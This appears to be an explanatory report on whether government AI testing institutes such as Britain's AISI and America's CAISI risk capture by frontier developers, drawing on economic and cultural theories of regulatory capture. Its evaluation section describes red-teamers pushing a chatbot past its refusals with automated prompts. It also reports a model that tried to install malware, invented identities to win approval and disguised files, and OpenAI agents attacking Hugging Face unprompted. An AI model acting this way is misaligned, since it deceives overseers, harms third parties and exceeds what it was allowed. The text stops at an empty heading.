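# Cognitive capture of government AI safety institutes: hiring from developers, reliance on their models, and shared beliefs

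## What government AI institutes do and what powers they have

Government AI institutes are small public bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They report what they find to officials and usually to the companies that built the models. These companies, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The best funded institute is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in November 2023 at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

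Suppose OpenAI is about to release a new model and AISI tests it. Some of AISI's senior staff used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI agreed to the test, but no British law requires it to agree to the next one. Can a public body in this position judge the company's model independently, or will its staff come to see the risks much as the company does? That depends partly on what the institutes do and on their powers to compel others, which are fairly limited.

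### Where the institutes sit in government

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of a government department, not an independent agency. It says it tests leading AI systems before and after release, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and looks for remedies through its own research and more than £15 million in grants to outsiders. Its researchers study how much AI systems could help with cyber attacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, whether systems behave as their makers intend, and how people might keep control of systems that do not. They also study whether AI can sway people's opinions.

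Until the summer of 2026, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July and dissolved that department, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reported. Under the government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AISI passed to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and the Cabinet. The AI Security Institute's website still placed the institute within DSIT in October, and its footer had not changed by the end of November, but the website is out of date. The government's own page for the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* records that the department existed only until 2026, and the Cabinet Office has since announced AISI's senior appointments. The same fact sheet gave the Cabinet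 Office the lead on AI adoption across the civil service, so the department responsible for AISI is also responsible for getting officials to use AI.

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The release also describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and research on commercial AI, so its intended role includes both evaluating developers' models and serving as their liaison with the government.

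CAISI formally remains in the Commerce Department, but its lines of authority have begun to shift. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report of 12 October 2026 by the news site The Information, described a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said the White House arrangement was informal.

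### A model evaluation, from request to report

AISI evaluates a model with the developer's consent. Its voluntary agreements with the major developers give it pre-deployment access, meaning permission to examine a model before its public release. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

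The developer then supplies the model. A public chatbot refuses many dangerous requests, which hides what the underlying model can do, so developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. Some testing takes place in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part.

With the safeguards removed, testers can measure a model's capability, meaning how much it could help someone who meant harm. AISI asked models from Anthropic and OpenAI to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, and found that the models could finish it much faster. To test safeguards, testers leave the refusals in place and try to get around them. The New York Times watched four of AISI's experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send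 it thousands of automated prompts until it produced detailed instructions. The same red team, a group that simulates attackers, needed about six hours to extract hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Testers want both kinds of result because a broken safeguard matters much more if the model could really help to make a weapon.

Testers also watch what a model does when left to act on its own. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a trial in which Anthropic's model Mythos, without being specifically instructed to, reportedly tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to look harmless. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. Such behaviour is hard to score. Sayash Kapoor, who has studied the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out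 many steps without a person prompting each one), told the Associated Press that older methods check only the end result, such as whether the agent booked the right flight, and so miss serious mistakes along the way. He also said that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Without one, testers have to decide for themselves what counts as a worrying result, and their background and assumptions can influence that decision.

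After testing a model, AISI gives its findings to the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the red team. AISI also works with Britain's national security agencies and publishes some of its research. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. But it shares a good deal of its work only with certain agencies and companies. CAISI now discloses even less. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Outsiders often have no published findings from which to judge whether either institute went easy on a company.

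### Neither institute is a regulator

AISI and CAISI cannot withhold a licence, fine a company or order a product off the market, as a regulator can. Eastern Eye notes that AISI does not approve or ban models. If its testers find something alarming, the developer still decides whether to release the model.

The Associated Press compares AI oversight with car safety regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests vehicles, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. American AI companies, by contrast, agreed voluntarily under President Biden to share details of their models with the new division at the Commerce Department, and in September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact. Testing AI models is a little like crash-testing cars, but the safety standards that should follow the tests are missing.

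Britain has discussed going further. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Narayan promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary". But in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told ITPro that his plans created no new regulatory powers, set no dates and required nothing of developers.

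The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them.

### Money and staff

Published figures for the AI Security Institute's funding range from £66 million to £360 million, mostly because they count different things. The institute gave its funding as £66 million per financial year in mid-2026. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece of September 2026, cites that sum alongside £240 million that the government granted in 2025. The grant would cover between three and four years at the annual rate, so it probably funds the institute's budget for several years, in which case adding the two figures would count the same money twice. The New York Times reported total government backing of £360 million in May 2026 but did not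 give a period.

On 24 October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI ahead of that month's budget, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This announcement came after the £360 million, so the new money cannot be part of that sum. AISI also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, but it shares them with other users, and their value should not be counted in its budget.

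CAISI receives about $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts that at roughly one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which is consistent with the £66 million figure but not with the larger ones.

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI had roughly 100 employees. The institute's website claimed over 100 technical staff in both June and October, and it also lists policy, operations and strategy teams, so the total is presumably somewhat higher than the Times figure. The only indication of CAISI's size is the Associated Press's description of it as "tiny".

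### Names and leaders to December 2026

Both institutes originally had "safety" in their names, and both have since removed it. They have also changed leaders often, as the list below shows.

- November 2023: Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, whose founding director was Oliver Ilott. The American body, which the Biden administration created, was at first the US AI Safety Institute.
- February 2025: DSIT renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and added a team on criminal misuse, as reported by Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Later that year the Trump administration gave the American institute the name CAISI.
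- September 2025: Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Ilott as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Ilott had moved up to run AI policy at DSIT.
- April 2026: CAISI gained a new director and lost him within days, when the administration dismissed him. His successor, evidently the Chris Fall whom NIST named as director in May, resigned after a few months.
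- August 2026: Ilott became head of the prime minister's new AI Taskforce, a separate unit for overall AI strategy, as announced in Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).
- September 2026: Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time posts at the end of the month. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).
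- October 2026: news reports were calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name matches the vocabulary of an order that Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", which The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence".
- November 2026: AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who hold that title in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by de Zoete and Burnikell. Beaumont was still interim director in May, so the handover came at some point between.

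In November, CAISI had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director. In August, NIST had identified its head as Arvind Raman.

### What it would mean to capture such a body

Industry capture of these institutes is a concern even though they have no power over the industry, because governments deciding whether to regulate AI rely on them to assess how dangerous the models are. Their staff choose which dangers to test for, how to interpret ambiguous results and how much to publish, and a company that would benefit from light regulation has an interest in all of those choices.

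Regulatory capture occurs when a public body persistently favors the interests of the industry it oversees over the public interest. This might happen to AISI and CAISI if staff hired from developers bring the companies' outlook with them or hope to return to those companies. It might also happen if an institute that needs a company's model grows reluctant to offend that company, or if officials and developers come to agree, without any pressure, on which risks deserve attention.

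## The economic theory of regulatory capture

The best-known explanation of why a public body might end up serving an industry comes from the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Many economists then assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures, but in 1962 Stigler and Claire Friedland had studied electricity companies and concluded that regulation did little to control their prices. Stigler wanted to know why governments kept up a system that worked so badly. His answer, as Carrigan and Coglianese summarise it in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, was that regulation is a product like any other, which politicians supply and industries try to buy.

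### What an industry buys and how it pays

A government can force people to pay taxes and obey rules, which no company can do. Stigler thought an industry could profit from that power in four ways. The most obvious is a subsidy. By 1968 American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments, sometimes without carrying any mail. But a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it, so established firms usually prefer rules that keep new competitors out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, approved no new major carrier in 40 years, according to *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall.

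An industry may also want the state to hold back substitutes for its product, or to promote complements, which people buy along with it. Railways gain when the law limits the size of trucks, and airlines gain when the public pays for airports. Finally, an industry may want the state to fix prices above the competitive level. Companies that fix prices among themselves risk prosecution, and any of them may undercut the rest. A public body can set the price legally and punish companies that undercut it.

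Politicians need votes and money, and industries can supply both. Companies contribute to campaigns, raise funds, find jobs for party members and give contracts to politicians' businesses, such as law firms. They also help get friendly voters to the polls.

The public has far more votes than any industry, so Stigler had to explain why the public so often loses. Suppose a rule raises prices by $2 a year for each of 50 million households, and five companies share the resulting $100 million equally. Reading the rule isn't worth a household's time to save $2, but each company stands to gain $20 million and can afford a good lobbyist. The five companies can also agree on a plan easily, while the households would have to organise millions of people, most of whom would rather leave the work to somebody else. Mancur Olson had described this problem of collective action six years before Stigler's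 article.

Stigler did not claim that every large industry gets all it wants. Politics is less predictable than trade, and small firms sometimes do better in it than their size would suggest. He saw no point in scolding officials, and compared criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission for tending to favour the railways it regulated to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He thought the Commission's behaviour would change only when its political support changed and its members' rewards stopped depending on their services to the railways.

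### Stigler's evidence

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of rule made by American states. One kind limited the size and weight of trucks during the 1930s, as trucking grew. The theory predicted that these limits would follow the interests of powerful industries, and they did. States whose farmers relied more on trucks had looser limits. States where railways carried freight over shorter distances had stricter limits, presumably because trucks compete best with trains on short routes.

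Stigler's other test concerned licences for occupations such as beauticians, architects, lawyers, embalmers and dentists. He expected a state to license an occupation earlier if it had more members there and if more of them lived in cities, where organising is easier. States did generally license the larger occupations earlier, but he described the results as "not robust".

Neither test rules out the older view that states were protecting the public. As Carrigan and Coglianese explain, a thinly populated state would have long railway hauls because its customers live far apart, and it could also safely allow heavier trucks because fewer people are on the roads. Its truck limits could therefore look like a favour to an interest group even if legislators had considered only safety. Similarly, a state with many dentists also has many patients who cannot judge a dentist's skill, so it has more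 reason to license dentists.

Later events also fit the theory poorly. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, removing the kind of barrier that Stigler thought industries acquired. Governments also passed environmental and consumer laws that industry strongly opposed. A former regulator writing in ProMarket, an economics and politics commentary publication, recalled that companies usually opposed the rules he worked on, and called Stigler's general claim "a kind of fairy tale". An earlier assessment in ProMarket (2021) was more favorable, but acknowledged that the theory does not easily explain how regulation begins or ends.

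### Peltzman's politician

In 1976, Sam Peltzman turned Stigler's idea into a mathematical model and gave consumers a larger role. A politician who gives producers everything they want will anger consumers, who also vote. In the model, politicians therefore look for the policy that wins the most combined support from producers and consumers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that buyers want a quantity equal to 100 minus the price, and that the product costs nothing to make. At a price *p*, the industry earns a profit of *p*(100 − *p*). Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay, is ½(100 − *p*)². Suppose also that a dollar of consumer surplus wins the politician only half as much support as a dollar of profit, because consumers pay less attention. Then:

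support = *p*(100 − *p*) + 0.5 × ½(100 − *p*)²

Support changes with the price, *p*, at a rate of 50 − 1.5*p*. It is greatest where that rate is zero, when *p* is about 33.

| Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (competition) | 0 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 33.3 (politician's choice) | 2,222 | 2,222 | 3,333 |
| 50 (monopoly) | 2,500 | 1,250 | 3,125 |

Profit peaks at the monopoly price of 50, so a small price cut costs the industry almost nothing and still pleases consumers. The politician keeps cutting until a further cut would lose more support from the industry than it would gain from consumers. If consumers grew angrier and the weight on a dollar of their surplus rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the price would fall to 20. It would fall to zero only if consumers counted as much as producers.

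Peltzman's result is that ordinary politics gives an industry part of what it wants. A rule that partly suits AI developers could therefore easily be a compromise, and does not by itself show that they control the government.

### A stricter definition

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although writers now routinely associate it with him. In Carpenter and Moss (2013), *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of essays, the legal historian William Novak and the judge Richard Posner both object that scholars have used the concept loosely. Posner calls its history "short" and "inglorious". Writers often confuse taking over a public body with obtaining a favourable law in the first place. Earlier political scientists had mostly described companies that made an existing agency serve their purposes, while Stigler explained how an industry could acquire the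 whole system of regulation.

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process, or its result, in which regulation repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry, through the intent and action of that industry. The last condition means that an accuser has to show that the industry wanted the change and did something to bring it about. An official who makes an honest mistake that happens to help a company has not been captured, and neither has an agency that goes easy on business because the president, for his own reasons, ordered it to.

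They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the industry's influence does so much harm that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new agency and policy. Under weak capture, the influence makes regulation less useful, but the public still benefits from having the regulation. AISI would be weakly captured if it avoided one embarrassing test to please a developer but went on finding serious flaws with the others. Strong capture would require it to do more harm than good, perhaps by reassuring Parliament so much that Parliament never passed a law it would otherwise have passed.

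### What a developer could gain from a testing institute

AISI and CAISI can provide few of the benefits on Stigler's list. They cannot license companies, fix prices or restrict substitutes. The test results they share with a developer are a modest subsidy in kind, but the largest developers could pay for such tests themselves.

The institutes' staff also differ from the sellers of regulation in Stigler's theory. Carrigan and Coglianese fault him for treating legislators and bureaucrats as though they had the same incentives. Civil servants who test chatbots have no use for campaign contributions, but a developer could offer them future jobs or threaten to withdraw its model from testing. These are means of material capture, which works through self-interest, and a developer would use them only if it expected something worthwhile in return.

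A developer might want a mark of approval. Hospitals and banks can't easily check a model's safety themselves, and they might be reassured if a government institute had examined it. AISI has offered little such reassurance. It issues no approvals, and it let reporters watch its red team break a chatbot's safeguards. CAISI would suit the developer better, because the developer could mention the test and customers could not read the unpublished findings. Even so, the mark would be worth far more if it protected the developer against lawsuits, which neither institute can offer.

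Voluntary testing could also help developers to delay binding law. A minister who can point to an institute that already tests the newest models is under less pressure to legislate. Britain fits this pattern, since it has an institute and has promised legislation without setting a date. But a government that wants investment may delay legislation without any pressure from industry, and some developers have been asking for law. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. As Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later proposed legislation that would also require audits and limit how far AI systems could take over the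 work of improving themselves.

A company that only wanted delay would be unlikely to make these proposals, though it might still prefer a mild federal law to stricter laws that vary by state. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have overridden parts of state AI law. He thought some of it was stronger than an existing proposal and some of it weaker, and judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Another critic, Nathan Calvin, complained that the bill would make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including its support for SB 53, California's AI safety law, and Mowshowitz accepted that they were substantial. The bill is better evidence for the delay theory than anything at the institutes, but it concerns lobbying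 in Congress, and a developer that can lobby legislators directly has less need to capture a testing institute.

Influence on later standards is a more plausible benefit for developers, especially at CAISI, which is part of a standards agency. If legislators eventually require tests, officials will probably begin with existing methods, and the companies that helped to develop those methods will find them easier to satisfy. In his November essay, Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that it would like "to formalize over time". He also noted that the White House accord with AI companies had recommended steps like Anthropic's to the whole industry. This is influence, but to call it capture, a critic would have to show that the resulting standards served Anthropic at the public's expense, for instance by leaving out a test that its models would fail.

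### Rules that shut out rivals

A developer could also use such standards to burden its competitors. If every company had to pay $5 million a year for an audit, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it on the audit, while a startup with $20 million would spend 25 percent. Townhall makes this argument against Amodei's proposals. It adds that product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, would be harder on large developers because the cost grows with what the product does. The suspicion that developers would use standards against competitors fits Stigler's theory, in which industries usually prefer control of entry to other benefits from government.

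The usual answer is to exempt small companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that simple rules with size thresholds would protect startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Two AI safety laws, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. The startup in the example would then pay nothing. Startups reply that such exemptions do not really spare them, which may be true if they rent their models from a large developer that can pass on its costs. A threshold also does little for a fast-growing company about to cross it, and an established developer has most reason to fear that kind of company.

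The argument works less well for Meta, which Townhall names as the competitor most at risk. The column reports that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in the previous year, so it could easily pay for audits. Meta would have more to fear from a rule that did not suit open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot easily withdraw a model after people have copied it, so an order to stop distributing a dangerous one would come too late. Such a rule might therefore be justified even if it shut out a competitor. Stigler tended to assume that an industry's interest and the public's must conflict, but here they could coincide.

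None of this lets the institutes exclude anybody today, but they could if the law required companies to pass their tests before releasing a model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, called this "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China, as Fortune (2026) reported. On its present budget, CAISI probably would have a queue, and a developer that already had a testing agreement might get through it sooner. Such a law would give the institute real power over developers, which would make it much more valuable to capture.

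### The exchange between Amodei and Sacks

Sacks had first accused Anthropic of capture in October 2025. He said it was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that hurt startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said about risk. That is probably true, but it doesn't refute the charge, because a company can want a rule for safety and also know that the rule will hurt its rivals.

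The argument resumed on a larger scale in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers slow down the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He was alarmed by the growing use of AI to build better AI, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He first proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators, "such as METR", a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety practices and would report incidents. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this and called on governments to require it of the other developers. As later steps, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the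 pace of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian countries.

Sacks replied on 13 September in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could slow down whenever they liked. He said they should stop pretending that "antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel", or that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He also objected to sending the same evaluators to police competitors who were not at the frontier. He argued that companies already had good reason to be careful, because a damaging cyber attack by their products would expose them to enormous lawsuits. If Anthropic and OpenAI insisted on their preferred regulation before slowing down, he wrote, people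 would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

Sacks's suspicion about a cartel is reasonable. Leading companies that agree to produce less and seek government approval are asking for something close to the price-fixing on Stigler's list. But Sacks pays too little attention to why they would need an agreement. If Anthropic or OpenAI slows down alone, its customers can go to the other. A joint slowdown would solve that problem but might well break antitrust law, which is why Amodei said that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Lawsuits are only a partial substitute, since they come after the harm and require victims to prove who caused it.

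President Trump took a different line from Sacks, asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* recounts his question and responds with Stigler's argument, made 50 years earlier, that industries seek regulation because they expect to benefit from it.

Other critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf replied in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. METR cannot fine anyone,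 and for now the evaluators work at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. Amodei did want governments to make the evaluators compulsory, which partly meets Karpf's objection.

Sacks feared that Amodei's plan would lead to rules that protect the largest developers from competition, and Karpf feared that it would leave those developers to supervise themselves. Stigler's theory allows for both, because an industry will want more regulation or less depending on which is more profitable. This also makes the accusation of capture too easy, since a critic can say that Anthropic opposes a law to avoid regulation or supports one to keep out competitors. To be credible, a critic has to name a particular rule, explain who would lose by it, and show what the company did to get it.

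The dispute over METR is easier to check. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, run by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and became independent in 2023. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and its staff include former Anthropic employees. By the account in Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026), Sacks was right about the staff's ties. Several of METR's funders also have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying AI risk. But METR says it accepts no money from the companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees. It raised $71 million from donors in six months. It does accept access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and large amounts of free usage for its tests.

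Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They may publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions for matters such as customer data. This right to publish is a real protection, and more than outsiders can currently count on from CAISI. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, however, and there are few obvious substitutes for METR. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* referred to METR's "monopoly on trust".

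METR is a private body, so its capture would not strictly be regulatory capture unless a law gave it a public role. But its position resembles AISI's, with staff from the developers and models on loan from them. Under Stigler's theory, we would look for influence through money and jobs. METR refuses the companies' money, but its staff could still come to see AI much as their former colleagues do, without being offered anything. Carrigan and Coglianese's last criticism of Stigler was that he gave officials only a narrow range of selfish motives. In Carpenter and Moss's edited volume, James Kwak tried to explain how an industry can influence officials who have no such motives.

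## Cultural and cognitive capture

In Stigler's theory, politicians and officials get something in return for helping an industry. Many American officials who relaxed bank regulation before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 seem to have got nothing in return and to have believed they were serving the public. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) calls an industry's influence over such officials cultural capture, because it works through group identity, status and personal relationships and needs no exchange of favours. Cultural capture can lead to cognitive capture, in which officials sincerely define problems and solutions the way the industry does.

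### Buiter's criticism of the Federal Reserve

The economist Willem Buiter had described this state of mind in August 2008, at the central bankers' annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, had spent a year lending to financial firms and cutting interest rates to contain a panic. Buiter brought 141 pages of criticism, according to *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008), a post on the Atlanta Fed's macroblog.

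Buiter complained that the Fed kept choosing the kind of help Wall Street liked best when it had better options. For example, it lent government securities to Wall Street dealers and let each dealer's own clearing bank value the assets the dealer pledged in return. The bank had reason to be generous to its customer, so the Fed risked accepting poor assets at inflated prices. Buiter also objected to an emergency interest rate cut of three-quarters of a percentage point in January 2008, because the only news he could find behind it was falling share prices and fear in the financial sector.

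Buiter blamed "cognitive regulatory capture", in which officials absorb an industry's aims and view of reality "as if by osmosis". He did not think that anyone had bribed or threatened the Fed. In his words, the Fed "listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears". Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, replied in *Central Banks and Financial Crises* (Blinder 2008). He listed Buiter's charges and added, "other than that, it did well!" He also noted that Buiter took the financial community's praise for the Fed as a symptom of the problem. But such praise is weak evidence of capture, because bankers would applaud a wise rescue as well as an overgenerous one.

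Buiter admitted that a central bank might cut rates after a fall in share prices because the fall predicts a weaker economy. Lehman Brothers failed about three weeks after he spoke and the crisis grew far worse, so the cuts look less excessive now. His point about the pledged assets is stronger, though haste or habit could explain that mistake as well as capture could.

### Group identity

People can favour their own group even when psychologists have assigned them to it at random or by some trivial trait. In one such experiment that Kwak cites, participants who were asked to share out money gave more to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. Outside the laboratory, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than trainees from other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random.

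A regulator who sees bankers as people like herself will probably trust what they tell her. How she sees her own job matters too. Kwak's example is a lawsuit that Barbara Smiley, a Californian, brought against Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, Citibank's federal regulator proposed to classify late fees as "interest", which meant Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. An official could honestly believe that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper, and she would believe it more easily if she saw herself as a guardian of efficient markets rather than a defender of ordinary customers.

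The revolving door strengthens this sense of shared identity. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak argues that, whatever those jobs were worth, regulators and lobbyists had become the same people at different points in their careers. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial company by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named the bank regulator they worked for.

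That is only an anecdote, but it is hard to imagine an Environmental Protection Agency inspector saying the same at a chemical plant. People often join that agency because they want to protect the environment. Few people became bank regulators to protect customers from banks, because before 2010 no federal agency had that as its main task.

### Status

People treat someone better when they believe that person has high status, even if the status means little. In one experiment, researchers gave participants a trivia quiz and named some of them "stars", supposedly for their scores but actually at random. Other participants then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. People also copy those they look up to. Kwak mentions a society where people listen more to great turtle hunters than to others on public affairs.

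Before the crisis, finance had wealth, glamour and academic prestige. At the peak of its popularity, 40 percent of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work took jobs at financial firms. Several winners of the Nobel Prize in economics favoured efficient markets and financial innovation. Kwak thinks this prestige mattered most when regulators could not judge an argument for themselves, as with the rules on how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The existing rules treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The alternative was statistical models that famous economists supported but nobody had tested in practice, and regulators who could not follow the mathematics had to rely on someone else's word.

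Regulators had some reason to rely on economists, and Kwak accepts that academic support can be a fair sign that a theory is correct. But backing the models would also make a regulator look sophisticated, and she might not know how much that had influenced her.

### Relationships

In 2009, the economics blogger Steve Randy Waldman attended a meeting with US Treasury officials where, according to Kwak, the only material benefit on offer was cookies. Waldman wrote, "I have been corrupted, a little," having come away flattered and more sympathetic to the officials.

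Most people want to be liked by those they see often. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on how fast the colleagues behind her worked, since they could watch her, but the effect disappeared if their shifts rarely overlapped. Regulators also meet the same people repeatedly, usually from industry. Gary Gensler, who headed the agency that regulates derivatives, said in 2011 that large institutions or corporations probably accounted for more than 90 percent of 475 recent meetings. A coalition of hundreds of progressive organisations had supported financial reform in Congress, but when the agencies began to write the detailed rules, it could not send people to meetings as often as the banks could.

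Kwak expects all these influences to grow when problems are complex, when new products leave officials without precedents, and when nobody argues forcefully for the other side. In an interview with ProMarket, he said technology companies meet some of these conditions, because their work is highly technical and people see it as the future. But they often face powerful opponents, such as the telecoms companies that fought them over rules for internet traffic.

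### The argument step by step

Kwak's argument can be reduced to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials often have to decide questions that the evidence does not settle.
2. When they are uncertain, they rely partly on social cues, such as whether they identify with, admire or know the person making an argument.
3. Industry supplies more of these cues than other groups do.
4. Therefore, over many decisions, officials drift further toward industry's positions than the evidence justifies.

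The uncertainty officials face does not excuse every favour to a bank. The Office of Thrift Supervision allowed IndyMac, a mortgage lender, to backdate an injection of capital so that it looked healthier than it was. Material capture explains this better than cultural capture, because the agency was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and seems to have attracted them by promising lax regulation. Kwak acknowledges that uncertainty is also a problem for the theory, since it is hard to prove that officials turned away from the public interest if nobody could tell at the time which policy would serve it best.

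The experiments make it likely that social cues influence officials, but they do not measure how much. A participant dividing a small sum among strangers has little to lose by favouring her own group, whereas a regulator has to give reasons, answer to superiors and hear from opponents. But hearing from opponents may not change much. When Citibank's regulator proposed in 2003 to override more state laws, it received over 2,700 comments. Most people who wrote their own letters opposed the proposal, and the regulator refused to change the proposal's main point, though it may have had the better argument.

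Whether industry supplies most of the cues depends on the agency. Kwak makes a good case for finance and a much weaker one for environmental regulation, where campaigners also have standing and regular access. An industry may also be divided. Georg Rilinger's *Who captures whom?* (2021), a sociological study of electricity regulation, points out that regulators usually deal with several interests whose representatives have similar backgrounds. In that case, identity, status and relationships may not predict which interest prevails.

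Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing counteracts capture. A new president can appoint tougher officials, and a crisis can embarrass an agency into being stricter. Kwak told ProMarket he thought cultural capture had become somewhat less common in finance after 2008 for roughly that reason.

### Corruption, ideology and good evidence

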